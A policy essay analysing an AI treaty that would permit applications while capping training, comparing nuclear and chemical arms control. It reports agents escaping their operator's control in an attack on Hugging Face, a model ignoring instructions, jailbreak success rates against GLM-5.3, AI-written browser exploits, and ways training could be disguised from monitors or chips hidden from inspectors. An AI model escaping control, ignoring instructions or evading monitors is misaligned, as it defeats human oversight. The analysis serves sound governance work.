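Suppose companies invent 1,000 new uses of AI a year, five of them are dangerous, and officials need six months to judge each one. If the terms allow only uses on an approved list, the 995 harmless ones start six months late. A list of prohibited uses avoids that delay but lets the five dangerous ones run for six months before officials ban them. A state focused on AI applications would prefer the list of prohibitions, unless it believed one of those five could cause a catastrophe.

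The same choice arises for the models that chips may run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, leans toward a list of approved models, because nobody can reliably show that an unlisted model cannot do forbidden AI research. Such a list would be hard to enforce because chips would have to prove which model they were running, and the closest precedent, the software locks that protect films and music from copying, has a poor record.

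### Nuclear energy and enrichment

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. Article IV recognizes their right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. In return, parties without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency monitors over 700 declared facilities with some 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to figures Scher and colleagues collected for MIRI's draft treaty.

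The civilian nuclear industry did well under this bargain. About thirty countries run nuclear power plants, and several of them, including Japan and the Netherlands, enrich uranium but have not built a bomb.

The weak point of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that it allows enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, reactor fuel often around 4%, and bomb material about 90%. By the standard formula, reaching 4% takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. A state can therefore legally acquire most of what it needs for a bomb. By 2021, Iran was enriching uranium to 60% at plants it had declared to the IAEA.

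A state can also leave a treaty, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, before testing a bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this in their proposed AI treaty by requiring a departing state to give a year's notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, though a state that has decided to leave might not comply.

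A nuclear power station needs enriched fuel, but its owner can buy it abroad. Similarly, a hospital needs a good model but does not need to train one. An AI treaty could therefore protect the use of models without protecting the ability to make new ones. But several governments insisted on enriching their own uranium because they did not want to depend on foreign suppliers. After years of American chip controls, Beijing would probably feel the same way about models.

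### Chemicals by purpose and by the tonne

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans making any toxic chemical as a weapon but lets states make them for industrial, agricultural, research, medical and certain other peaceful purposes, in amounts that suit those purposes. Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine which plants must report their work and admit inspectors.

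Schedule 1 contains nerve and blister agents with very few peaceful uses, while industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, as the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains. A state may hold at most 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. The main thresholds for a plant are as follows.

| Chemicals | Example | Declaration above, per year | Inspection above, per year |
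|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g in most cases | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2A, starred | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A, other | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes in most cases | 200 tonnes |

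Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals faces routine inspection only if it handles ten times the amount that requires a declaration. Many companies therefore file a form every year and are never inspected. The declaration figures are in the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, and the inspection figures are in a guide from Singapore Customs.

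For sites that are inspected, a visit is a manageable nuisance. Staff brief the inspectors, give them a tour, open the relevant areas and show their production records, according to *Chemical Weapons Inspection*, guidance from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. In 2015 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was making 241 industry inspections a year across more than 80 countries.

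The system has missed a lot. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a weapons program, but its declaration was far from complete. OPCW (2026) reported that more than 100 locations may have been involved and that inspectors had visited only 20 of them since March 2025. OPCW investigators also found that Syrian forces had attacked with chlorine after joining. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, because water treatment and much of industry depend on it. Using it as a weapon was still illegal, but routine inspections could not detect such use.

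Lists also go out of date. An attacker used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the Chemical Weapons Convention did not list these agents in Schedule 1 until June 2020, although its ban by purpose had covered them all along.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear and chemical inspectors can measure something physical. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz also note that private companies lead AI development, that the technology is digital, and that it may change while diplomats negotiate. They are writing about military AI, but all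 of this applies to civilian models too.

Measuring by tonnage works for chemicals partly because industry uses them up. Phosgene that has gone into plastic is no longer available for a weapon. Using an AI model doesn't consume it, so a general model that reads X-rays at a hospital could still help someone write malicious software, even though the hospital's records would show a legitimate purpose.

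Training compute and chips are easier to count than the uses of a finished model. A large training run takes a known amount of arithmetic, and chips are physical objects kept in buildings. Inspectors can adapt the chemical thresholds to compute and chips, but not to a model's uses.

### The exemptions in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft combines both kinds of list. Small training runs need no approval, larger ones do, and those above a cap are illegal. The draft's technical body can exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exempt project might be allowed to train above the cap under supervision, or be presumed approved below it. The United States and China can each veto an exemption.

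The draft is more permissive toward research. It permits and encourages work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks, as long as the work does not advance general abilities. For example, improving a crop-disease detector is legal unless the work also produces a better way to train general models.

For training above the monitoring threshold, doubt counts against the developer. Suppose a car company wants to train a driving model with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of video. This takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, enough to need approval. Without an exemption, the company has to do the following:

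- submit all its code, all its training data and an estimate of the compute
- use only training methods on an approved list
- obtain written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site

Either inspector can refuse approval, so an American official could hold up a Chinese car company, and a Chinese official could do the same to Tesla. A government in a trade dispute would be tempted to use that power. Approving whole classes of narrow models in advance would remove much of the temptation.

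A secret project might discover a better training method on a few hidden chips, but it would still want a large cluster to exploit it. Scher points out that if the approved list limits every monitored cluster to known methods, the project can't use those clusters without revealing its discovery. Automated review could check the code without showing it to a human inspector. But a legitimate company with a new method would also have to wait for approval. Most fine-tuning is small enough to be exempt from the list, so the delay would mainly affect companies that train sizeable models from scratch.

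### What counts as a narrow model

These exemptions depend on officials being able to recognize a medical or driving model. A network that takes in scans and marks tumors is easy to recognize because it can't do anything else. But companies increasingly build applications on general models. A hospital assistant may be Kimi K3 with some extra training on patient records and instructions to discuss only medicine. Its weights still contain nearly all of K3's original abilities.

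Officials could judge such a system in several ways, but none is satisfactory. If they go by its declared purpose, as the CWC does, any developer can describe a general model as a medical one. They could look at the training data instead. Scher suggests, as one possibility, allowing no more than 5% of the training tokens to be code and requiring a low score on tests of AI research. That might keep a new model from becoming good at AI research, but it would also rule out most models that businesses use for programming. Testing the finished model is more direct, but evaluators can't yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Developers can try to remove dangerous skills, but so far the methods are not robust.

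Exempting each stage of development separately would be safer. Companies could freely use an existing general model in a narrow product and fine-tune it within a compute limit. Only models without broad training on text and code would be exempt from the cap on new training. China would keep its hospital assistants and simpler driving systems. A car company would get no exemption to train a large general model for its cars, and this restriction would burden China more as driving systems come to rely on such models.

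### When inspection costs more than the limit

To enforce its cap, MIRI's draft requires every cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000, so few hobbyists own them, but businesses that run large models on their own machines can easily come close to that threshold.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs

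$$\frac{1{,}000}{80} = 12.5$$

or at least 13 chips just to hold it. It also needs memory for the conversations in progress. Servers usually contain eight chips, so a company would buy two servers and land exactly on the line. A third server, whether for more users or as a spare, would put it over.

Kimi K3 is larger, with 2.78 trillion parameters. It needs 35 H100s at one byte per parameter, and 18 even when compressed to half a byte. A bank that ran K3 on H100s in its own building would therefore need a monitored facility, even if it had never trained a model.

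The draft counts chips by their speed and ignores memory, so companies that choose chips with more memory can run a large model on hardware that counts as fewer H100s. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them can hold the compressed K3. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has 96 gigabytes and about 15% of the H100's speed. Twenty-nine H20s can hold K3 at one byte per parameter but count as about 4.3 H100s. Slow chips with plenty of memory are poor for training but reasonably good for serving users. Negotiators could considerably ease the burden on China by keeping speed as the measure and letting such chips be sold freely.

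A company over the threshold has substantial duties. Its chips go on a register that the government updates at least every 90 days. The company must give 14 days' notice and get official approval before moving them. Broken chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction. The company may also have to move its machines to a larger data center and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this acceptable because cloud computing already works that way, but it is less acceptable to a bank that keeps its AI on an isolated network so that no data leaves the building.

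Inspections also cost small sites more relative to the price of their hardware. Suppose monitoring takes $150,000 of staff time a year at a site of any size. That is 20% of the hardware's price for a company with 24 H100s, worth about $750,000, but about 0.05% for a data center with 10,000 chips. The smaller company only runs and adjusts existing models, so the cap on training doesn't affect it and its entire loss comes from inspection.

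Across a whole country, too, small sites could far outnumber large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that attributes about 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of these were in data centers of 10,000 chips and the other 10% were in installations averaging 40 chips. Inspectors would then have about 100 large sites and 2,800 small ones to watch. At the OPCW's 2015 pace, visiting each small site once would take almost 12 years. A country that succeeded in spreading AI through its economy would have many such small sites.

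If the technical body decides that it can't tell whether chips are doing something forbidden, the owner has to switch them off. This clause could be far more disruptive than any inspection visit. Such shutdowns would be rare with mature monitoring, but with the tools of 2026, a strict reading could shut down ordinary services because nobody could prove them harmless. Present uses lost (*P*) would then be enormous. China would want the clause to apply only to clusters large enough for a forbidden training run.

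### Raising the floor

The simplest relief is to start monitoring at a larger cluster size, as other proposals already do. Koopmanschap and Barten show that *A Narrow Path* would regulate clusters above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or roughly 100 H100s, and that Aguirre would start at about 1,000 H100s.

A higher floor lets a company do more training below it. One H100 can do about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP of training in a year, based on the hardware figures in MIRI's draft.

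| Monitoring starts above (H100-equivalents) | Most that a site at the floor could train in a year | Data centers of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Unknown |
| 100 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 335 to 1,325 |

The last column relies on estimates from 2023 that cover all labeled data centers, including many without AI chips, and probably undercount Chinese ones.

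A floor of 100 would spare the bank that runs K3, even with a second copy of the model. But a site of that size could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. It would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵, so this floor makes more sense with a cap of 10²⁵. A more lenient floor needs a higher cap if the cap is to hold, so a floor of 1,000 suits a cap of 10²⁶.

Raising the floor would also exempt more research from monitoring. Much research already falls below even MIRI's floor. Peter Barnett, in an analysis Scher cites, found that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them properly takes more chips. With a floor of 100 or 1,000 H100-equivalents, developers could run many of those tests unmonitored.

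A low floor is hard to enforce because inspectors can't find small sites that nobody declares. Satellites can usually spot a data center of 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment. At 1,000, the equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 everything fits in a 12-meter shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 can't be ruled out if a government actively hides its chips. So a low floor would put honest businesses under inspection while a determined cheat stayed hidden. Defenders of a low floor can reply that it makes any undeclared cluster illegal, which gives employees a definite violation to report.

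### Telling inference from training

Another approach is to leave the chips where they are and check only what kind of work they do. A company that serves users would then reveal much less than if it handed over its code and data.

Recent tests are encouraging. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electric current that chips drew while running 17 open-weight language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their system used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. A version of the system hardened against disguises, but not shown the one being tested, still caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four.

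This partly fills a gap that Ansari (2026) pointed out in April in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari rated such classification as ready for use with cooperative cloud companies, but found no systematic test against deliberate evasion. The fourth disguise matters because a state would have far more resources than two researchers. A 3% error rate would also produce about 260 false alarms a year at a site that ran only inference and was checked once an hour. Inspectors could combine many readings before reacting, which would help unless the same unusual program kept causing the error.

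Distinguishing training from inference also would not always show whether a site is complying. Fine-tuning is training, so the system would flag a factory that was legally adjusting a model. Inspectors would have to measure how much training took place as well as detect it. The system could also miss reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its computing time generating attempts, which is inference. An agent that does forbidden AI research is also running inference. To catch it, inspectors would need automated screening of users' prompts and the model's answers, which few hospitals or ministries would accept.

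Other devices are further from use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records the traffic between a cluster and the outside world for later checking. The gateway would sit at the edge of the site, and neither country would have to trust the other's chips, but so far the design is only schematic. Counters inside the chips could measure computation more precisely. Ansari reports estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

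### Watching only the largest sites

The lightest design would monitor only data centers above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. There are few of them, satellites can find most without permission, and permanent inspectors would add little to the data centers' expenses. Nearly every hospital, bank and factory would avoid inspection unless it rented computing power from one of these sites.

Monitoring the largest sites might have been enough to catch frontier training two years ago, but it probably isn't now. A site with 9,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over four months, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than that. This monitoring would still cover companies that train where they also serve millions of users, but a company that wanted to avoid inspection could train in a smaller building.

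A compromise modeled on the chemical treaty could require many sites to report but fewer to receive visits. Owners of more than 100 H100-equivalents might file a yearly declaration, those with more than 1,000 might also receive occasional visits, and only those with more than 10,000 would have permanent monitoring. The bank with 35 chips would have no obligations, and a hospital group with 200 would only file the declaration.

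False declarations would be the main risk. The operator of a site with 900 chips could claim to be serving customers while training a model with almost 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Even if inspectors visited 5% of the smaller sites at random each year, a cheating site would have a 77% chance of going five years without a visit. The parties would therefore need a right to demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, and the inspected state cannot refuse, but no member has ever used it.

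## Whether dangerous capabilities can arise from permitted applications

Terms that exempt AI use in factories, hospitals and offices reduce risk only if the work they permit cannot produce dangerous capabilities. The case for such terms depends on three premises.

1. The worst dangers need AI systems more capable than today's.
2. Developers can build those systems only with inputs that the terms restrict, mainly large training runs and research compute.
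3. Permitted applications do not supply those inputs.

If these premises are all true, the terms reduce the worst dangers while applications continue. But the premises hold better for some dangers than for others. A person who wants to attack others with AI may not need a better model than those already available, while an AI system would probably have to be more capable than today's to escape human control permanently.

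### Cyberattacks with existing models

To break into a computer, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because it considered the model dangerously good at both steps.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence two months later. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) on an index of about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about writing exploits. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free usage for the search, and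 earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model on simulated networks, where an attacker must complete a long series of steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on these simulations. Mythos Preview completed one of them in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. Tom Quinn reported for the news site digit.fyi that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

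Less than five months later, anyone could download a model with similar skills. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai said in August that it would hold back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai then released the weights under a license that allows almost any use. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

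They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent testers were also impressed. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

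*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) provides the most concrete demonstration. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix some time before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to identify the flaws they repaired, then wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. The model needed the published fixes as clues, so Firefox's developers could remove much of this danger by shipping updates sooner.

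This evidence falls well short of showing that someone with GLM-5.3 could shut down a country's power grid. But the model already makes serious crimes easier to commit, and limits on future training would not remove it from the computers that hold it. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren 2026) reports that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) has concluded that nobody can now keep such abilities from malicious users and that organizations must prepare. Defenders also benefit from these models. The organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

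MIRI's draft treaty is meant to preserve "current, safe AI applications". Calling current applications safe was easier to justify in November 2025, before the public could download a model that writes browser exploits.

### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is thinner and more mixed. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. In its September 2026 report on tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in capability in advance.

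The best experiment on real laboratory work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), used older models. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble building a routinely used laboratory virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants had the internet, and the other half also had the best models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off.

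Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, but those with AI got further through most of the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

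The trial had nine successes in all, too few to detect a moderate effect on the main result. Models have also improved a great deal since it began. OpenAI's o3-pro, one of the best models at that time, scored about 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That gain of about 25 points is slightly larger than the one between GPT-4 and o3-pro. But only a new trial could settle whether a chatbot can teach someone to keep cells alive, because an index of general ability is weak evidence of that.

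Open models seem to be close behind in biology too. The nonprofit SaferAI found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on both biological and hacking tasks, and it refused none of the risky requests it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Existing models may therefore already help someone make a known pathogen, although nobody has shown that they help much.

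### Why loss of control probably needs better models

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even very large cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. They worry more about AI that permanently takes power away from people, because nobody could then correct the mistake.

To do that, a system would have to keep itself running for months while governments tried to stop it, find money and computers, and handle unexpected events. Current models seem to lack the judgment for this. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, and no model could reliably meet its standards. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the models did best at coding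 and data analysis and worst at designing experiments and interpreting results. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did escape their operator's control, but the attack ended after six days and did little damage.

So the first premise seems sound for loss of control for now, but it may not stay sound for long. In METR's original results, the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled every four months. If that trend held through 18 months of negotiations, models would end up handling tasks about 23 times as long. A treaty that exempted existing models would then leave much more capable ones in use than the same treaty signed today.

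### Post-training and distillation

The second premise is that better systems need large training runs and a lot of research compute. Developers have recently made much of their progress in other ways. OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o, though their pretraining loss was almost the same. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, and Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reinforcement learning.

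GLM-5.3 is a good example because Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to VentureBeat's *GLM-5.3 is here with advanced cyber capabilities*. Z.ai improved the model through more post-training, including practice at finding flaws in controlled environments. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing center CAISI, had found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Two months later, GLM-5.3 scored between the leading closed models of March and April on Epoch AI's cyber index. The tests differ, but Z.ai seems to have kept pace with the frontier for another release without training a new base model.

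Post-training also has limits. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' compute and could no longer grow as quickly. If that is right, developers will eventually need larger base models or much more compute to keep improving their systems. A cap on training compute would then restrain them, but only after they had used up the easier gains from post-training.

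A treaty could also limit post-training directly. MIRI's draft allows 10²³ FLOP of it for models that predate the treaty. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Suppose it uses 30 billion of them for each token. Generating a token of practice and then learning from it takes about 8 operations per parameter, or 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the allowance would cover

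$$\frac{10^{23}}{2.4 \times 10^{11}} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{11}\ \text{tokens}$$

At 50,000 tokens per attempt, the model could practice hacking more than 8 million times. An allowance of 10²² FLOP would reduce that to about 800,000 attempts. A company could still fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 24 billion tokens of its own documents, so the smaller allowance would barely restrict factories and hospitals. But 16 H100s can do 10²² FLOP in about a week, and inspectors would be unlikely to find a job that small. A limit on research compute would cover this work at large AI companies, and would be easier to check there.

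Distillation needs even less computing. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1. The small model then solved 73% of the problems from a hard American high-school mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the same small model had reached only 47%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek used each one twice, the fine-tuning took

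$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is less than a sixth of the amount at which monitoring starts in MIRI's draft.

A model trained purely on a stronger model's answers will rarely surpass it overall, so distillation by itself does little to produce the more capable systems behind the worst dangers. It does spread existing abilities and make them cheaper to run, and the lower cost matters for misuse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. If that pattern held for hacking, an ordinary gaming computer could run a model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview by the spring of 2027.

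Negotiators would find it hard to stop distillation without harming applications. Counting the compute the larger model uses to write training examples toward the cap would hardly help, since it would have added only about 20% for DeepSeek's small model. Counting the compute used to train the larger model would put nearly every useful small model over the cap, including those that factories can afford to run. The remaining option is to keep the strongest models private and have their owners watch for customers who collect answers in bulk. Chinese policy encourages open releases, and this option would end them at the frontier.

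It is unclear how much of China's progress depends on distillation. The newsletter Interconnects attributes the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to careful work on data, algorithms, architecture and training environments, and says the company competed with Anthropic and OpenAI using far fewer resources. If so, Chinese developers could continue to improve their models without training them on the outputs of American ones.

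### Spending more on inference

A user can get better results from an unchanged model by letting it work longer or try many times. In AISI tests of models released up to February 2026, raising the token limit for a simulated attack from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%.

Repetition helps in a simple way. If a model succeeds with probability *q* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

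$$1 - (1-q)^{n}$$

If attempts are independent, a model that completes an attack 3 times in 10 has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model may get stuck at the same place every time, and a defender may notice the early failures.

Repetition helps most when the attacker can recognize a success immediately. An exploit either works or fails, so a program can pick out the successes from thousands of attempts. Repetition helps less in biology, where someone has to check each suggestion in a laboratory, and less in choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. Longer inference therefore increases the danger of cyberattacks more than it increases the other dangers.

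A cap on training compute does not limit how much inference an attacker can use. An attack using 100 million tokens from a model of Kimi K3's size would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a bank's programming agent might use as much overnight for an ordinary software repair. A ceiling on inference per task would therefore stop useful agents along with dangerous ones. AI companies can look for signs of misuse on their own machines with only a modest burden on honest customers, but nobody can monitor an open model that runs on an attacker's computer. Better defenses are probably the only answer to attacks with open models, and defenders can spend more on inference too.

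### Specialized models, user data and chips

The third premise is that permitted applications supply none of the restricted inputs. Drug discovery is an obvious test case. Its models learn from genetic or protein sequences and need much less computing power than a frontier language model.

In September 2025, researchers from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that models of this kind had generated complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers built and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. One of the models had 7 billion parameters and had trained on about 2.4 trillion units of DNA, which takes about 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the lowest cap under discussion. MIRI's draft would require approval for such a run, but it also encourages drug discovery, so officials might well approve it.

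The experiment does not show that anyone can design a virus that spreads among people. Bacteriophages are small and well understood, and the developers had left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data. That precaution is voluntary. A treaty could set a separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A 2023 US executive order used 10²³ FLOP for reporting on such models. This would burden a fairly small number of drug and crop companies, most of which could continue under supervision. Language models would remain a separate source of help. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists acknowledge using them almost as much as specialized tools such as AlphaFold.

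Mass deployment also produces data. Much of the 500 trillion tokens that Chinese users consumed each day in June was repeated text or the models' own writing. If only one token in 10,000 were new and useful, a year at that rate would still yield about 18 trillion useful tokens, roughly the lower estimate of what Moonshot used to train K3.

Records that show whether an agent's work succeeded are the most useful, since reinforcement learning needs a score. In September 2025 the company behind the programming tool Cursor trained its code-completion model on users' reactions to its suggestions. The model then made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This is a solid gain for one product, but there is little public evidence that such data makes a model more capable in general.

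Dean and Larsen's limit on research compute counts customer traffic that a company reuses for training, so it would restrict this source. Products would improve more slowly, but existing services would continue. A blanket ban on learning from users would do more harm, because a factory's agent could no longer learn from its own mistakes. A better rule would let a company use a customer's data to improve that customer's product but not to train general models, though auditors would struggle to enforce it.

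Permitted applications contribute most to dangerous capabilities through the chips they run on. A country that serves AI to its whole economy needs an enormous number of data centers. By the earlier rough estimate, the chips that serve China's users might complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. In practice it would take longer, because many inference chips are slow at training and lack the fast connections that a large run needs. But a state that left the agreement would already have most of the hardware for a frontier project, and it would have more every year if AI Plus succeeded.

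This weakness is hard to remove because deployment requires the chips. Negotiators could reduce it by favoring slow chips with plenty of memory and by requiring long notice of withdrawal. Neither measure would hinder a hospital or factory much, but even together they would only lengthen the time a state needs to break out.

### How soon frontier abilities reach China

Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so the lag of those models is a reasonable guide to how soon frontier abilities reach an application-focused state. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures this lag as the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because the measured lag grows by a day each day until the next release.

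Averages over a longer period are slightly higher. Epoch AI puts the lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. It adds that either kind of model is good enough for work a person could do in under eight hours. That is encouraging for a state that mainly wants to use AI, because a freeze would leave it with open models that can already do many ordinary jobs.

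According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for models released before GLM-5.3, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Public tests may understate the lag. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot practice on.

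Suppose American and Chinese developers agreed in December 2026 not to go beyond the best models then in use. If these delays held, China would reach that level in general ability around March or April 2027, and in hacking by about the middle of the year.

During those months, open models would become more dangerous even though the frontier did not advance. In October, the open model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, and the best closed models scored 171. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release widely, had scored 165. Open models could therefore overtake Mythos Preview without anyone breaking the agreement. To prevent this, the parties would have to restrict open releases or post-training as well as frontier training. That would require China to give up the last upgrades it could expect from catching up.

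Raschka's figures cover only publicly available models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones. If an agreement let companies release models they had already trained, both China and attackers would keep receiving upgrades for longer. If it barred those releases, American companies would have better models than anyone else for as long as it lasted, which Beijing would hardly accept.

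After China had caught up, further progress could come only from the routes the terms left open, and low caps and research limits would make it slow. Other countries might still pass the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States and China made an agreement, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They also thought an American pause without China would gain only about six months. Given China's lag in late 2026, it would probably gain less.

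Beijing has its own reasons to worry about what Chinese companies release. Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* reports that expert groups convened by TC260, a Chinese standards committee, have discussed terrorists' misuse of open models and whether AI could help novices make biological weapons. Beijing might therefore accept a narrow rule that delayed the release of models with dangerous hacking or biology skills, particularly since Z.ai has already delayed one release voluntarily. A two-week delay is too short to help defenders much, but six months might be long enough to fix many of the flaws that a new model could exploit.

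### Dangers of wide deployment

Some dangers come from the widespread use of AI, even without better models or malicious users. Singer argues that China's plan could cause problems if it succeeds. If AI spreads through the economy in a few years, graduates may find that the jobs they trained for are gone, and many people may become emotionally dependent on AI companions. Chinese officials take at least some of these risks seriously, since the AI Plus directive itself calls for assessments of the risk to employment.

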